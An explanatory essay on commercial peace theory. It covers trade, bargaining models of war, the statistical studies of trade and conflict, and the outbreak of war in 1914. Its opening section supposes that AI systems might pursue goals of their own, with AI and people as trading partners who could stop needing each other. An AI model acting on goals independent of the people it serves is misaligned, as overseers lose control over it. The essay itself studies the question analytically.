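# Trade, unequal dependence and peace: what research on states predicts for people and AI

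## The argument that mutual dependence prevents war

Commercial peace theory is the claim, developed in political philosophy, economics and international relations, that economic ties between parties make war between them less likely. The usual reasoning is that each side gets something from the other that it would lose in a war, so each has a reason to keep the peace. If this is right, it raises the question of what happens once one side stops needing the trade.

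The question of whether mutual dependence prevents war has mostly been about states, but it now also bears on artificial intelligence. AI systems rely on people for chips, electricity, repairs and money, and people rely on AI systems for a growing amount of their work. If AI systems came to pursue goals of their own, they and people would be something like trading partners, and one might hope that neither would want a fight. But more capable systems might also take over the work they now need people to do, while people's reliance on them kept growing. Research on states cannot settle what would happen then, because states differ from software in many ways. It does offer a detailed account of how mutual need is supposed to keep the peace.

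Montesquieu wrote in Book 20 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace. Two nations that trade make themselves "reciprocally dependent", he argued, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He also thought that commerce softened manners by spreading knowledge of foreign customs and letting people compare them. Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing that the spirit of trade "cannot coexist with war" and sooner or later takes hold of every people. Norman Angell, an English journalist, restated the case shortly before the First World War, and the war damaged his reputation. As Philip Luck and Christopher Meissner summarise him in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Angell held that interdependence had made war between great powers too costly to pursue.

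Montesquieu's point about manners depends on contact between peoples, so the effect might last even if they no longer needed each other's goods. Most later theory has built on his point about buying and selling, which would stop applying once that need ended.

### What it means to depend on someone

A party's dependence on a relationship is what it would lose if the relationship ended and it turned to the best available replacement. Two parties are interdependent when both would lose something. A country that buys all its wheat from a neighbour, but could buy the same wheat elsewhere for two per cent more, depends on the neighbour very little, even if it imports a lot. Much of the statistical work on trade and war nevertheless uses trade volumes. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) cites two earlier critics, Mark Gasiorowski and Mary Ann Tetreault, who objected that such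 figures measure interconnectedness rather than interdependence.

A party stands to lose whatever it gains from trade compared with having no trade at all. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) list the usual sources of these gains in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, a survey of the economic theory. Countries gain by specialising in goods they make at a lower opportunity cost than their partners do (comparative advantage). They also gain from producing at larger scale for a bigger market, and from access to more varieties of a product than they would make at home.

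A party's outside option is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. A shopper's outside option is another shop. For a government in a territorial dispute, it is often war, and trade matters because it makes war a worse option.

### How trade could restrain a government

The simplest mechanism is the loss of trade. If two governments fight over a province, merchants on each side lose their customers on the other, and each government has to count those lost gains among the costs of the war. Economists call this the opportunity cost of war. The higher it is, the less attractive fighting is compared with a settlement.

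This argument works only if war stops trade. Levy and Barbieri (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, point out that most liberal and most realist theories share this assumption. The evidence for it is mixed. Gartzke and colleagues report that Levy and Barbieri found states often trade with the enemy during a war, while Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite later work by Glick and Taylor that found war does disrupt trade. How much war disrupts trade presumably depends on the goods and the war, so how much trade restrains states from fighting would vary too.

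Trade can also prevent war by giving governments credible information about each other's resolve. In a crisis, each government claims that it would rather fight than give way, but the other has little reason to believe this, since a bluffer would say the same. A government can make its claim more credible by cutting a valuable economic tie and accepting the loss, which a bluffer would be reluctant to do. The other side can then conclude that the government is willing to fight, and settle.

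Gartzke and colleagues illustrate this with the Agadir crisis of 1911. France sent troops to the Moroccan city of Fez in June, and Germany saw this as a bid for control of Morocco and asked for compensation. Talks broke down in July and war seemed close. French and British lenders began to pull their funds out of German banks. By September Germany had a financial crisis that threatened the convertibility of its currency into gold, a system all three countries valued. In November it signed a treaty that recognised Morocco as a French protectorate.

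Gartzke and colleagues' other case is Suez. Britain and France attacked Egypt on 31 October 1956, after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the canal. The United States began to sell pounds on 5 November and told Britain that it would keep selling, and would block British access to International Monetary Fund reserves, until the troops withdrew. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Suez fits the theory less well than Agadir does. They concede that one may doubt whether the United States would have used force against its allies, so it is unclear which war the signal replaced. The threat to sterling looks at least as much like pressure as like a display of resolve.

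The third mechanism works through groups within a state. Trade creates groups that depend on it, such as exporters, importers, shippers and the banks that lend to them. These groups would bear much of the harm from a war, so they press their government to avoid one, and a government that needs their money or votes has to listen. Montesquieu saw a version of this inside states. He argued that the richest traders could send their wealth abroad without a trace, so rulers had to govern more wisely. More recently, Etel Solingen, whose work Gartzke and colleagues summarise, argues that coalitions with an interest in open markets can form ties across borders and strengthen one another at home, until the governments of a whole region want much the same things and have less to fight about. A milder form of the same pressure may affect how states handle the disputes they do have. Davis and Morse (2018),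 in *Protecting Trade By Legalizing Political Disputes*, argue that political disputes depress trade, and that states anxious to protect it are more likely to take those disputes to court.

But lobbying does not always favour peace. Paul Papayoanou, another scholar in the same summary, looked at states that are content with the existing order and trade heavily with a state that wants to overturn it. Business groups in the contented state support only those conflicts that protect their interests, which makes it harder for their government to stand up to the challenger. The challenger can then extract concessions by threatening to cut off trade. In this case, business groups lobby to protect their interests, as the theory expects, but this weakens the check on the government most likely to start a war.

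### The bargaining model

The opportunity-cost argument is incomplete, although it sounds obvious and political scientists took some time to see what was missing. The standard model for showing the gap comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever division of the disputed territory a war produces, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Anyone who wants to explain a war between rational governments therefore has to explain why they did not make such an agreement.

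Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A therefore accepts any peaceful share of at least 50, and B concedes up to 70 because it needs at least 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war would, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

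If the prize is worth 1, $p$ is A's chance of victory, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs of war, the range runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. Its width is the sum of the costs, so higher costs leave more room for a deal. A's chance of victory only moves the range up or down, so military strength affects who gets how much.

Fearon's argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. The second is that neither government likes to gamble for its own sake. The third is that the prize can be split finely, or that one side can compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. He thinks the third usually holds in principle and mentions the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska, but he concedes that nationalism has made it much harder for leaders to trade land this way.

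Now let peace also bring each side trade worth 15, all of which war would destroy. A compares the 50 it expects from fighting with its share of the prize plus 15, so it accepts anything from 35. B compares 30 with its own share plus 15, so it concedes up to 85. The range was 20 wide and is now 50 wide. The same arithmetic shows how much depends on what war really destroys and what each side can replace:

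| Situation | A accepts from | B concedes up to | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Trade worth 15 to each, all lost in war | 35 | 85 | 50 |
| Same trade, but half of it continues during war | 42.5 | 77.5 | 35 |
| Same trade, but each side could replace two-thirds of it elsewhere | 45 | 75 | 30 |

The last row has a counterpart in a 2008 model by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig. According to Garfinkel and Syropoulos, trade between two rivals widens the range in that model, while each rival's trade with third countries narrows it. A country with many partners has less to lose from a break with any one of them.

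But even the first row has a range of deals that both sides prefer to war, so the model still needs an explanation for why anyone fights. Fearon gives two main reasons. Governments have private information about their strength or determination and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a deal, especially when the balance of power is about to shift.

Private information can eliminate the range of divisions both sides would accept. Suppose A still puts its own chance of victory at 0.6, while B, which knows something about its army that A does not, puts its own chance at 0.7. B now expects 60 from a war and concedes no more than 40, but A wants at least 50, so no division satisfies both. With the trade added, A accepts from 35 and B concedes up to 55, so a deal is possible again. This example is about as favourable to the commercial peace claim as any could be.

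Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, explain why it is hard for the two governments to avoid the problem by sharing what they know. If B could get a larger share just by claiming to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim. A strong B can therefore get its larger share only by taking a real risk of war that a weak B would not dare to take.

In these models, states also arm in peacetime. Each side's chance of victory depends on its weapons, so each has reason to spend on them even if it never expects to fight. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe how trade can reduce this spending. Suppose two rivals use land to produce different goods, which they sell to each other. If A arms and takes more of the land, B produces less of the good that A wants to buy, and the price of that good rises. A loses part of what it gained, so it arms less in the first place. When the two rivals instead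 sell the same good to outsiders, each profits if the other produces less, so both arm more.

### Morrow's objection

In the earlier example, the most that A could get from B without a war rises from 70 before trade to 85 with it. A government considering whether to press a new claim now faces a neighbour with more to lose, and so with more reason to give in.

Morrow's core objection, in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* (1999), is that governments know how much they trade before any dispute begins and take account of its effect on both sides. Trade makes the side that might start a dispute less willing to fight, and so less likely to start one. But it also makes the target less willing to fight, and therefore readier to make concessions, which makes starting a dispute more attractive. Morrow concludes that the net effect is indeterminate.

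The objection is that trade widens the range, but a wider range is not enough to prevent war. Both sides can see the extra room and try to take it. In the example, A might end up with 36 or with 84, and either would be peace. The range itself does not determine which, and if one side gained far more from the trade than the other, the range would stretch mostly in one direction.

### The reply from signalling, and a correction to it

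Gartzke and colleagues illustrate a similar worry with an example. A and B again divide 100, but this time each is equally likely to win a war. Fighting costs A 20. It costs B between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely, and A doesn't know B's cost. A makes one offer, which B either accepts or fights. In their account, A offers 30, and B fights if its cost is below 20, which is half the time. Now suppose trade is worth 10 to each side. A knows that B values the trade, so it cuts its offer to 20. With the 10 from trade, B still gets 30 by accepting, so it refuses in the same cases as before. Trade lowers the offer but doesn't change the risk of war. They write that interdependence is "simply subsumed in bargaining".

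They allow an exception when war would cost B between 50 and 90, because B then expects no net gain from fighting and will concede the whole prize. But they think economic losses are rarely that large relative to the stakes of a serious dispute, so the exception applies mostly to minor ones.

Their own explanation of the commercial peace is signalling. To show how it works, they add a first move to the game, in which B decides whether to break the economic link before A makes its offer. If B's costs of war are low, it expects that it may have to fight, and fighting would end the trade anyway, so it gives up little by breaking the link early. If B's costs are high, it prefers to keep the trade and accept a poor settlement. A therefore learns from B's choice whether its costs are low or high. If B has broken the link, A makes a better offer, and B accepts it. Morrow had earlier reached the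 compatible view that trade gives governments a wider choice of costly signals, which may help them settle before a crisis escalates.

Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, then found a mistake in the worked case. Without trade, A's best offer is 40, not the 30 that Gartzke and colleagues gave. A can expect 50 if it offers 30, but 52.5 if it offers 40, because only a quarter of possible Bs refuse 40. With trade, A also has something to lose if B refuses, which makes it more careful, and its best offer stays at 40. B now gets 40 plus 10 from trade, which is at least as much as any B could expect from war, so every B accepts. On these figures, trade reduces the chance of war from 25 per cent to zero.

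Polachek and Xiang's general result uses units in which B's cost of war lies between 0 and 1. In those units, trade lowers the chance of war by half the sum of the two sides' gains, until the chance reaches zero, and changes A's offer by half the difference between those gains. For a given total gain, then, inequality between the two sides' gains affects the terms of peace in this model but not the chance of war.

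So the claim that opportunity costs cannot deter war looks wrong, at least in the game that Gartzke and colleagues used to make it. The signalling explanation still holds after the correction, but Polachek and Xiang observe that it is less of a rival explanation than it seemed, because breaking an economic link conveys determination only if the break hurts the side that makes it. If B lost nothing, it could break the link as easily when bluffing as when determined, and A would learn nothing from the break.

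But Polachek and Xiang have not fully answered Morrow. Their game has a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and both sides know exactly what the trade is worth to each of them. More important, it starts with a dispute already under way, whereas Morrow was concerned with the earlier step, when a government decides whether to make a demand of a neighbour that has too much to lose from a war. A model can show that governments are tempted to make such demands, but we need the historical record to learn how often they have done so.

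## What studies of trade and war have found

Wars between states are rare, which makes them hard to study with statistics. The Correlates of War project, which compiles the data most researchers use, counts a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 military personnel die. By that standard, states fought fewer than 100 wars between 1815 and the early 2000s. Most studies therefore look at militarised interstate disputes, a wider category that includes threats, troop movements, blockades, attacks and war. They usually treat each pair of states in a single year as one observation. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) covers 536,381 of these pair-years from 1950 to 2000. Only 2,390 (0.45 per cent) involved a display of force or something worse, and fewer than a fifth of those involved war.

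Such data cannot settle Morrow's worry that a state may make demands on a neighbour with too much to lose, because if the neighbour gives way before anyone moves troops, the pair counts as peaceful. The studies can test whether trade keeps the peace, but they show almost nothing about the terms of that peace.

### The weak-link measure

The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett set the pattern for this research in the late 1990s. In *The Kantian Peace*, they studied the years 1885 to 1992 and found that trade, democracy and membership of international organisations all reduced disputes. The effects of trade and democracy also held outside the Cold War.

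To run such a test, a researcher needs a single number for how much the two states in each pair depend on each other. *The Trading Peace*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict data, describes Oneal and Russett's method. They add up the imports and exports between the two states, divide the total by each state's GDP, and keep the lower result. Suppose state A has a GDP of 1,000, state B has a GDP of 100, and they trade goods worth 10. The trade equals 1 per cent of A's GDP and 10 per cent of B's, so the pair scores 1 per cent.

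The amount of trade is the same for both sides, so the larger economy always has the lower figure. If B's economy halved and the trade continued, B's figure would rise to 20 per cent, but the pair's score would still be 1. If A's economy doubled instead, the score would fall to 0.5, although B would need the trade as much as before.

The weak-link assumption, as researchers call it, is that the less dependent state sets the limit on how much trade restrains a pair of states from war. One state is enough to start a war, and the state with less to lose is presumably more likely to start one. If the assumption is right, peace becomes less secure when either state's need for the trade falls below the other's, and greater need on the other side cannot make up for it.

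The bargaining model leads to a different conclusion. If the trade in the earlier dispute over a prize of 100 is worth 2 to A and 28 to B, instead of 15 to each, A accepts anything from 48 and B concedes up to 98. The range is still 50 wide, and in Polachek and Xiang's game the chance of war depends only on the total gain, which is unchanged. The weak-link measure would rate the two states as far less interdependent than before. The two approaches differ on whether B, which badly wants to keep the trade, can keep the peace by conceding more to A. The bargaining model assumes that it can. A score based only on the lower figure cannot show which approach is right, because it leaves out how much B has to lose.

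The estimated effects were large. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, by Russett, Oneal and Davis, covered 1950 to 1985. It estimated that a typical pair of bordering states would be 38 per cent less likely to have a dispute if their ratio of trade to GDP and its recent trend were both one standard deviation higher. The estimated effect of both states being democracies was about the same, a 35 per cent reduction.

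But this result can depend on the choice of method. *The Trading Peace* applies the weak-link measure to 1950–2014 and gets four different answers from four versions of the test. The first estimate has the expected sign but is not statistically significant. A test of whether the two states trade at all finds that trading pairs are significantly more likely to fight. Ranking the pairs by their scores gives no clear result, and a model that allows each pair its own underlying risk gives a significant peaceful effect. These tests are a teaching example and leave out standard controls such as democracy and alliances. The chapter warns that trying versions until one works is bad practice.

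A more technical criticism is that standard tests can overcount independent evidence. When one state attacks three neighbours, such a test treats this as three separate events. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* adjusts for geographical proximity and for links among disputes that share an initiator or target. With these adjustments, trade and the other variables in Oneal and Russett's theory lose most of their statistical power, although pairs of democracies still have fewer disputes.

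### Why Barbieri found the opposite

Katherine Barbieri, another political scientist, concluded in *Economic Interdependence* (1996) that closer trade ties were associated with more disputes. Her data covered 1870 to 1938, and she reported a similar pattern in later work.

Much of the disagreement comes from the measure. Barbieri divided trade with a partner by a state's total trade, where Oneal and Russett divided it by GDP. The two are related by a simple identity:

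$$\frac{\text{trade with partner}}{\text{total trade}} = \frac{\text{trade with partner}}{\text{GDP}} \div \frac{\text{total trade}}{\text{GDP}}$$

Barbieri measures a state's dependence on a partner as a share of its total trade, while Oneal and Russett measure it as a share of GDP. Dividing the second measure by the first gives the country's openness, which is its total trade as a share of GDP. A closed economy whose foreign trade is only 4 per cent of GDP, half of it with one neighbour, scores 50 per cent on Barbieri's measure and 2 per cent on Oneal and Russett's. An open economy whose foreign trade equals its GDP, with a twentieth of it going to that neighbour, scores 5 per cent on both. The closed economy is therefore ten times as dependent as the open one by Barbieri's measure, but less than half as dependent by Oneal and Russett's. Barbieri's measure has the advantage of reflecting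 how few other partners a state has. But a state that trades very little would not lose much if its main partner disappeared, and if closed economies are more warlike for other reasons, her measure will make trade appear to raise the risk of war.

Barbieri also combined the two states' shares differently. Her measure of interdependence rose with how important the relationship was to both states and how equal their shares were, whereas Oneal and Russett used only the lower share.

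Results also depend on which pairs of states a study includes. Oneal and Russett's early tests used neighbours and pairs that included a major power, reasoning that other pairs had little chance to fight. Barbieri included every pair with usable data. This adds many distant pairs that neither trade nor fight, so a test needs a good control for distance. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri's tests lacked one, even though distance sharply reduces both trade and conflict. Without that control, nearby states appear to fight because they trade, when their closeness may explain both.

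Trade records are also missing for many pairs of states, and there is no neutral way to handle the gaps. Oneal and Russett treated many missing records as zero trade, which Barbieri criticised. A zero is wrong if the two states did trade, and if they were also hostile, it exaggerates the link between low trade and conflict. But leaving these pairs out may remove cases in which hostility had stopped trade. In *The Trading Peace*, between 35 and 65 per cent of pairs have a score of zero in any given year, so the treatment of missing records can affect a large part of the data.

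Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, repeated their critics' tests on data for 1950 to 1992 and maintained that trade still reduced conflict. Their case looks stronger than Barbieri's, mainly because of how distance between states affects the results.

### Does trade cause peace, or peace cause trade?

War may reduce trade, which would explain some of the correlation between trade and peace even if trade had no influence on governments. Martin and colleagues estimate that a dispute cuts trade between the two states by 22 to 38 per cent in the year it occurs, depending on the method. In their fullest test, trade takes about 17 years to return to normal. Earlier studies disagree about the size of the fall, and *Rivalries war and trade* lists several that found little or none.

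One remedy is to use trade from earlier years. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal, Russett and Michael Berbaum traced how trade and conflict affected each other from 1885 to 1992. They still found that trade reduced disputes, especially those in which soldiers died. But merchants can anticipate a war, and if they withdraw two years before it, low trade will precede the war without having caused it.

Another approach estimates both effects at once, with one equation for how trade affects conflict and a second for how conflict affects trade. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny did this in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004) and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that such tests had not controlled properly for the size of the two states and the distance between them. Large states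 and close neighbours trade more and also have more occasion to fight, which can hide a peaceful effect of trade. With better controls, they found that trade reduced conflict and that conflict also reduced trade.

Their correction seems reasonable, but a model like this still depends on choosing the right controls. A better test would use a change in trade that had nothing to do with politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the great improvement in air transport relative to shipping between 1962 and 2014. This helped some pairs of countries much more than others, because some have a short air route and a very long sea route.

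A CSIS essay co-written by one of the paper's authors gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq. The sea route between them, through the Suez Canal and round to the Persian Gulf, is about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so better aircraft made little difference to them. Feng and colleagues can therefore compare conflict between pairs of countries whose trade grew because of aviation with conflict between pairs whose trade did not. Doubling trade reduced the chance of a militarised conflict by roughly 30 per cent and made governments less likely to regard each other as rivals. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, gave the same result.

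This is probably the best evidence that trade causes peace, although it is recent and other researchers have had little time to check it. The design works only if aviation affected conflict through trade alone. Aircraft also carry passengers, and more travel between two countries might reduce hostility, as Montesquieu expected when he wrote about manners. Some of the 30 per cent could come from this contact between people. The estimate also rests on pairs of countries for which air freight made a large difference, which probably excludes neighbours connected by road.

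### When a partner becomes replaceable

Martin and colleagues also tested their model, in which trade with third countries offsets the restraint that comes from trade with a rival. They measured bilateral openness as the average of what each state imports from the other, as a share of its GDP, and multilateral openness as the same figure for imports from everyone else. They took both measures from four years before the dispute to reduce reverse causation. The controls in the main test include past disputes, alliances, democracy and similar votes at the United Nations.

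The two kinds of trade had opposite effects, as the model predicted, and the effects were strongest for states close to each other. The authors then calculated what the risk of a dispute in 2000 would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level:

| Trade in 2000 | Average yearly chance of a dispute, pairs under 1,000 km apart |
|---|---|
| At its actual level | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
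| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Growing trade with each other had lowered the risk slightly, but growing trade with everyone else had raised it more. The net effect was a rise from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent, or about a fifth. The effects were extremely small beyond 2,000 kilometres.

On this account, two states could trade more with each other every year and still have less reason to keep the peace, because each was also finding other suppliers. However, the test uses trade with other countries as an indirect measure of whether a partner is replaceable, and that trade might raise the risk of conflict in some other way.

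The model also depends on two conditions. The first is that war with one partner does little damage to trade with the rest. Martin and colleagues find support for this, as a dispute has no significant effect on exports to third countries and reduces imports from them by only around 5 per cent. The second is that goods from different countries can replace one another. This condition fails if, for example, a factory needs parts from one country to use parts from another, and Martin and colleagues accept that trade with other countries might then lower the risk of war.

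*Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe* describes a period in which the first condition probably did not hold. It uses changes in wind and tropical cyclones to isolate the effect of Atlantic trade from the mid-seventeenth to the early nineteenth century. Growth in that trade lowered the likelihood of new conflicts within Europe by about 14 per cent, from a baseline of 2.3 per cent, partly because European states stood to lose Atlantic trade if they fought. Trade with outsiders can therefore restrain two rivals when a war between them would disrupt that trade.

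Martin and colleagues' finding on multilateral openness held up in most of their checks, but their finding on bilateral trade was weaker. The bilateral result was significant only at the 10 per cent level in their preferred test, and it disappeared when they looked only at changes over time within each pair of states. They blamed poor trade data for states in conflict. To get round this, they used two outside influences on trade: European tariff preferences for poor countries, and a pair's distance from other large economies. Both effects were then clear. In one version, they replaced the two measures with the ratio of trade with everyone else to trade with the partner, roughly the inverse of Barbieri's trade share. A higher ratio raised the risk of a dispute, so a high trade share went with peace, contrary to what Barbieri had found for an earlier period.

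*Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito 2025) casts doubt on these results. Ito repeated the main test on data for 1976 to 2014. Trade in the same year had the expected effects, but trade four years earlier, the measure Martin and colleagues relied on, had no significant effect of either kind. He also found strange values in their tariff variable. When he corrected them, the method stopped working and he abandoned it. His data cover a different period, so his findings don't straightforwardly refute the original paper, but the claim that replaceable partners are more likely to fight is less secure than that paper suggested.

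In his own tests, Ito found that trade reduced disputes mainly between democracies, and not at all between two authoritarian states. He suggests that voters and firms can punish an elected government for fighting an important trading partner. The effect is small even for democracies. His main estimate implies that doubling their trade lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points, in data where 0.44 per cent of pair-years contain one. When he weighted trade by how concentrated a country's trade is on a few partners, higher values went with fewer disputes, which fits the replaceability argument. But his equation does not include trade on its own, so the result may have little to do with concentration.

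### Capital, development and voters

Some of the peace credited to trade may have other causes. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer found that links through capital markets reduced disputes independently of trade, which fits their view that investors help governments to show resolve. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke attributed peace to open capital markets, economic development and similar interests between governments. Development matters in his account because rich countries gain less from conquering land. Advanced economies depend more on the skills of their workers, which are harder to seize than a mine.

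Countries that are rich or have open capital markets also tend to trade a lot, so a study that leaves out these factors could overstate the effect of trade. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* accounts for economic development in its analysis of fatal disputes from 1885 to 1992, and still finds a substantial effect of trade. It finds no significant effect of democracy when the poorer state's GDP per head is below 1,400 dollars. The aviation study also makes it less likely that wealth explains everything, because geography determined which pairs of countries gained most from air freight. Trade may still reduce conflict partly by making countries richer.

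Unlike these studies, *Valuing Peace* (2019), by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, observed people changing their minds about a conflict. Before the 2015 Israeli election, Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks. The voters received no political messages. Compared with voters who received no assets, they moved towards parties that supported the peace process, and became less opposed to concessions and more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

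Random assignment means that the assets caused the change. Following the market seems to have taught people what conflict costs the whole economy. Jha and Shayo do not think they were voting to protect the value of their own small holdings. The finding supports the idea that economic ties can create pressure for peace within a country, though more through learning than through fear of personal loss. It does not show whether a shift in votes would change how a government behaves in a crisis.

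### How large the effect is

Overall, the evidence favours the view that trade between two states modestly lowers their risk of conflict. Most of the studies that control well for distance and size find this effect, and the aviation study gives good reason to think it is at least partly causal. Estimates of its size vary widely. Martin and colleagues' calculation implies that the growth in trade between nearby states from 1970 to 2000 lowered their risk of a dispute by only about 7 per cent, even though bilateral openness rose by 154 per cent for the median pair. Feng and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 30 per cent for a doubling of trade.

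If the larger figure applied to states less than 1,000 kilometres apart, doubling their trade would reduce their yearly chance of a dispute from about 4.5 to 3.1 per cent, or from about one dispute every 22 years to one every 32. Most of those disputes would fall short of war. The reduction is worthwhile, but most of the risk would remain, and close trading partners could still fight a disastrous war, as they did in 1914.

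## Why war came in 1914 between close trading partners

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, with German support. Russia mobilised its army to help Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and on Russia's ally France, and Britain joined after German troops entered Belgium. The Balkan war became a general war in a week, and more than 10 million people died in it. Critics of commercial peace theory treat the war as the obvious counterexample, because countries on opposite sides had been among each other's best customers.

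### How much the great powers traded

In the years before the war, total trade was equal to 38 per cent of national output in Germany, 52 per cent in Britain and 54 per cent in France, according to figures that Gartzke and Lupu (2012) collect in *Trading on Preconceptions*. Austria-Hungary traded much less, at 16 per cent of output. Their data for 1913 also show how much of each country's trade went to each partner. The largest flows come first:

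| Pair | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Britain and France | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Britain and Russia | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| France and Russia | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |

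These are shares of total trade, as in Barbieri's measure, because GDP figures for the period are scarce. Where a country's ratio of trade to output is known, multiplying it by the trade share gives a rough share of output. Germany's trade with Russia was about 5 per cent of German output (13.5 per cent of 38 per cent). Britain's trade with Germany was also about 5 per cent of British output, and France's trade with Germany was about 6 per cent of French output.

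Germany and Russia both traded heavily with countries in the opposing alliance. Germany did about 32 per cent of its trade with Russia, Britain and France, and only 9 per cent with its ally Austria-Hungary. Russia did 45 per cent of its trade with Germany, and 27 per cent with its allies Britain and France combined.

### What Angell claimed

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer pays. The illusion was the belief that a country grows richer by taking territory from another. People often cite him instead as saying that a war between close trading partners could not happen. The Washington Examiner's *The Limits of Globalization and Hegemony*, for example, says he predicted that commerce had "finally rendered war obsolete".

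Angell reasoned that the wealth of an industrial country rests on credit and contracts, which an army cannot carry home. If German troops looted the Bank of England, the panic would spread to German banks and merchants who did business in London. If Germany annexed a province, the people there would still own their land and factories, so ordinary Germans would gain nothing. He also pointed out that investors paid more for the bonds of small states such as Belgium and Norway than for those of Germany and Russia, although the small states could hardly defend themselves.

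Angell's argument is compatible with war. He wrote the book because he thought governments still believed in the illusion, and a government that wrongly expects to profit from a war may well start one. In terms of the bargaining model, he was saying that the prize is worth less than governments think, which is separate from the point that they would lose trade by fighting for it.

The outbreak of war therefore exposes a gap in his argument without refuting it. The powers did not go to war in 1914 over colonies, although some German nationalists thought it worth breaking up world trade for a while to take territory from the older empires. The governments that made the decisions in July were mostly worried about their security, their allies and their standing as great powers, and a government can fight for those reasons while agreeing that conquest is unprofitable.

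### A war that began among the less integrated states

Gartzke and Lupu think 1914 on its own is a poor test of the theory, because starting from a war and working backwards leaves out the wars that trade may have prevented. They look instead at European crises from 1871 to 1913 and divide the continent into two groups. Britain, France and Germany traded heavily and invested in one another, and Russia depended on trade with them. Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and the states that had broken away from it did relatively little business with one another.

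The western powers and Russia had many disputes before 1914 that did not lead to war between them. In 1893 France sent gunboats to Bangkok to demand territory from Siam, a British client, and Britain persuaded the Siamese to hand it over. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, until France withdrew its troops. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese warships, and Britain chose not to retaliate, although it was Japan's ally. Germany backed down over Morocco after the crisis of 1905 and again after the Agadir crisis. France and Germany stayed at peace for 43 years, although each had detailed plans for invading the other.

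Crises further east usually ended in fighting. Serbia and Montenegro fought the Ottoman Empire in 1876, and Russia fought it soon afterwards. Serbia fought Bulgaria in 1885, Greece fought the Ottomans in 1897, and two more Balkan wars followed in 1912 and 1913.

Austria-Hungary and Serbia once traded a good deal. After Serbia started to buy more from France and formed a customs union with Bulgaria, Austria-Hungary refused in 1906 to import Serbian livestock, a dispute historians call the Pig War. Serbia found other buyers, and trade between the two countries fell dramatically. Gartzke and Lupu conclude that by 1914 their trade was too small to do much to prevent a war.

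Germany and Russia had both stayed out of the two Balkan wars. Gartzke and Lupu argue that they joined in this time because each government had learned from earlier crises that the more determined side won. Russia had abandoned Serbia's protest over Austria-Hungary's 1908 annexation of Bosnia, after Germany threatened war. Germany had declined to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia in 1912. Each wanted to look firmer next time, and one way to do this was to commit itself more tightly to its ally. An ally with little trade to lose suited this purpose, since it had less reason to hold back. As a result, decisions made in Vienna and Belgrade could now pull Germany and Russia into a war.

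Each government also expected the other to give way. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, said that the more energetically Germany supported Austria, the quieter Russia would stay. Russian officials thought that Germany and Austria would relent if Russia pushed hard enough.

This is close to what we would expect from Morrow's objection if trade makes each government more confident that the other will give way. Suppose that each of two governments loses 10 in prestige if it backs down, gains 10 if only the other does, and loses 100 if neither does and they go to war. A government that thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to back down expects to lose 12 by standing firm, which is more than the 10 it loses by backing down, so it backs down. Now suppose trade raises the loss from war to 150. If the government's estimate stays at 80 per cent, it expects to lose 22 by standing firm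 and has even more reason to back down. But if trade also makes it 90 per cent sure that the other will back down, it expects to lose only 6 by standing firm, so it stands firm. If both governments reason this way, each misjudges the other and they go to war.

Gartzke and Lupu similarly write that Germany and Russia each expected the other to yield, partly because interdependence had made war so costly. So although they defend the theory, they admit that trade can add to the danger of war if governments rely too much on it to restrain others.

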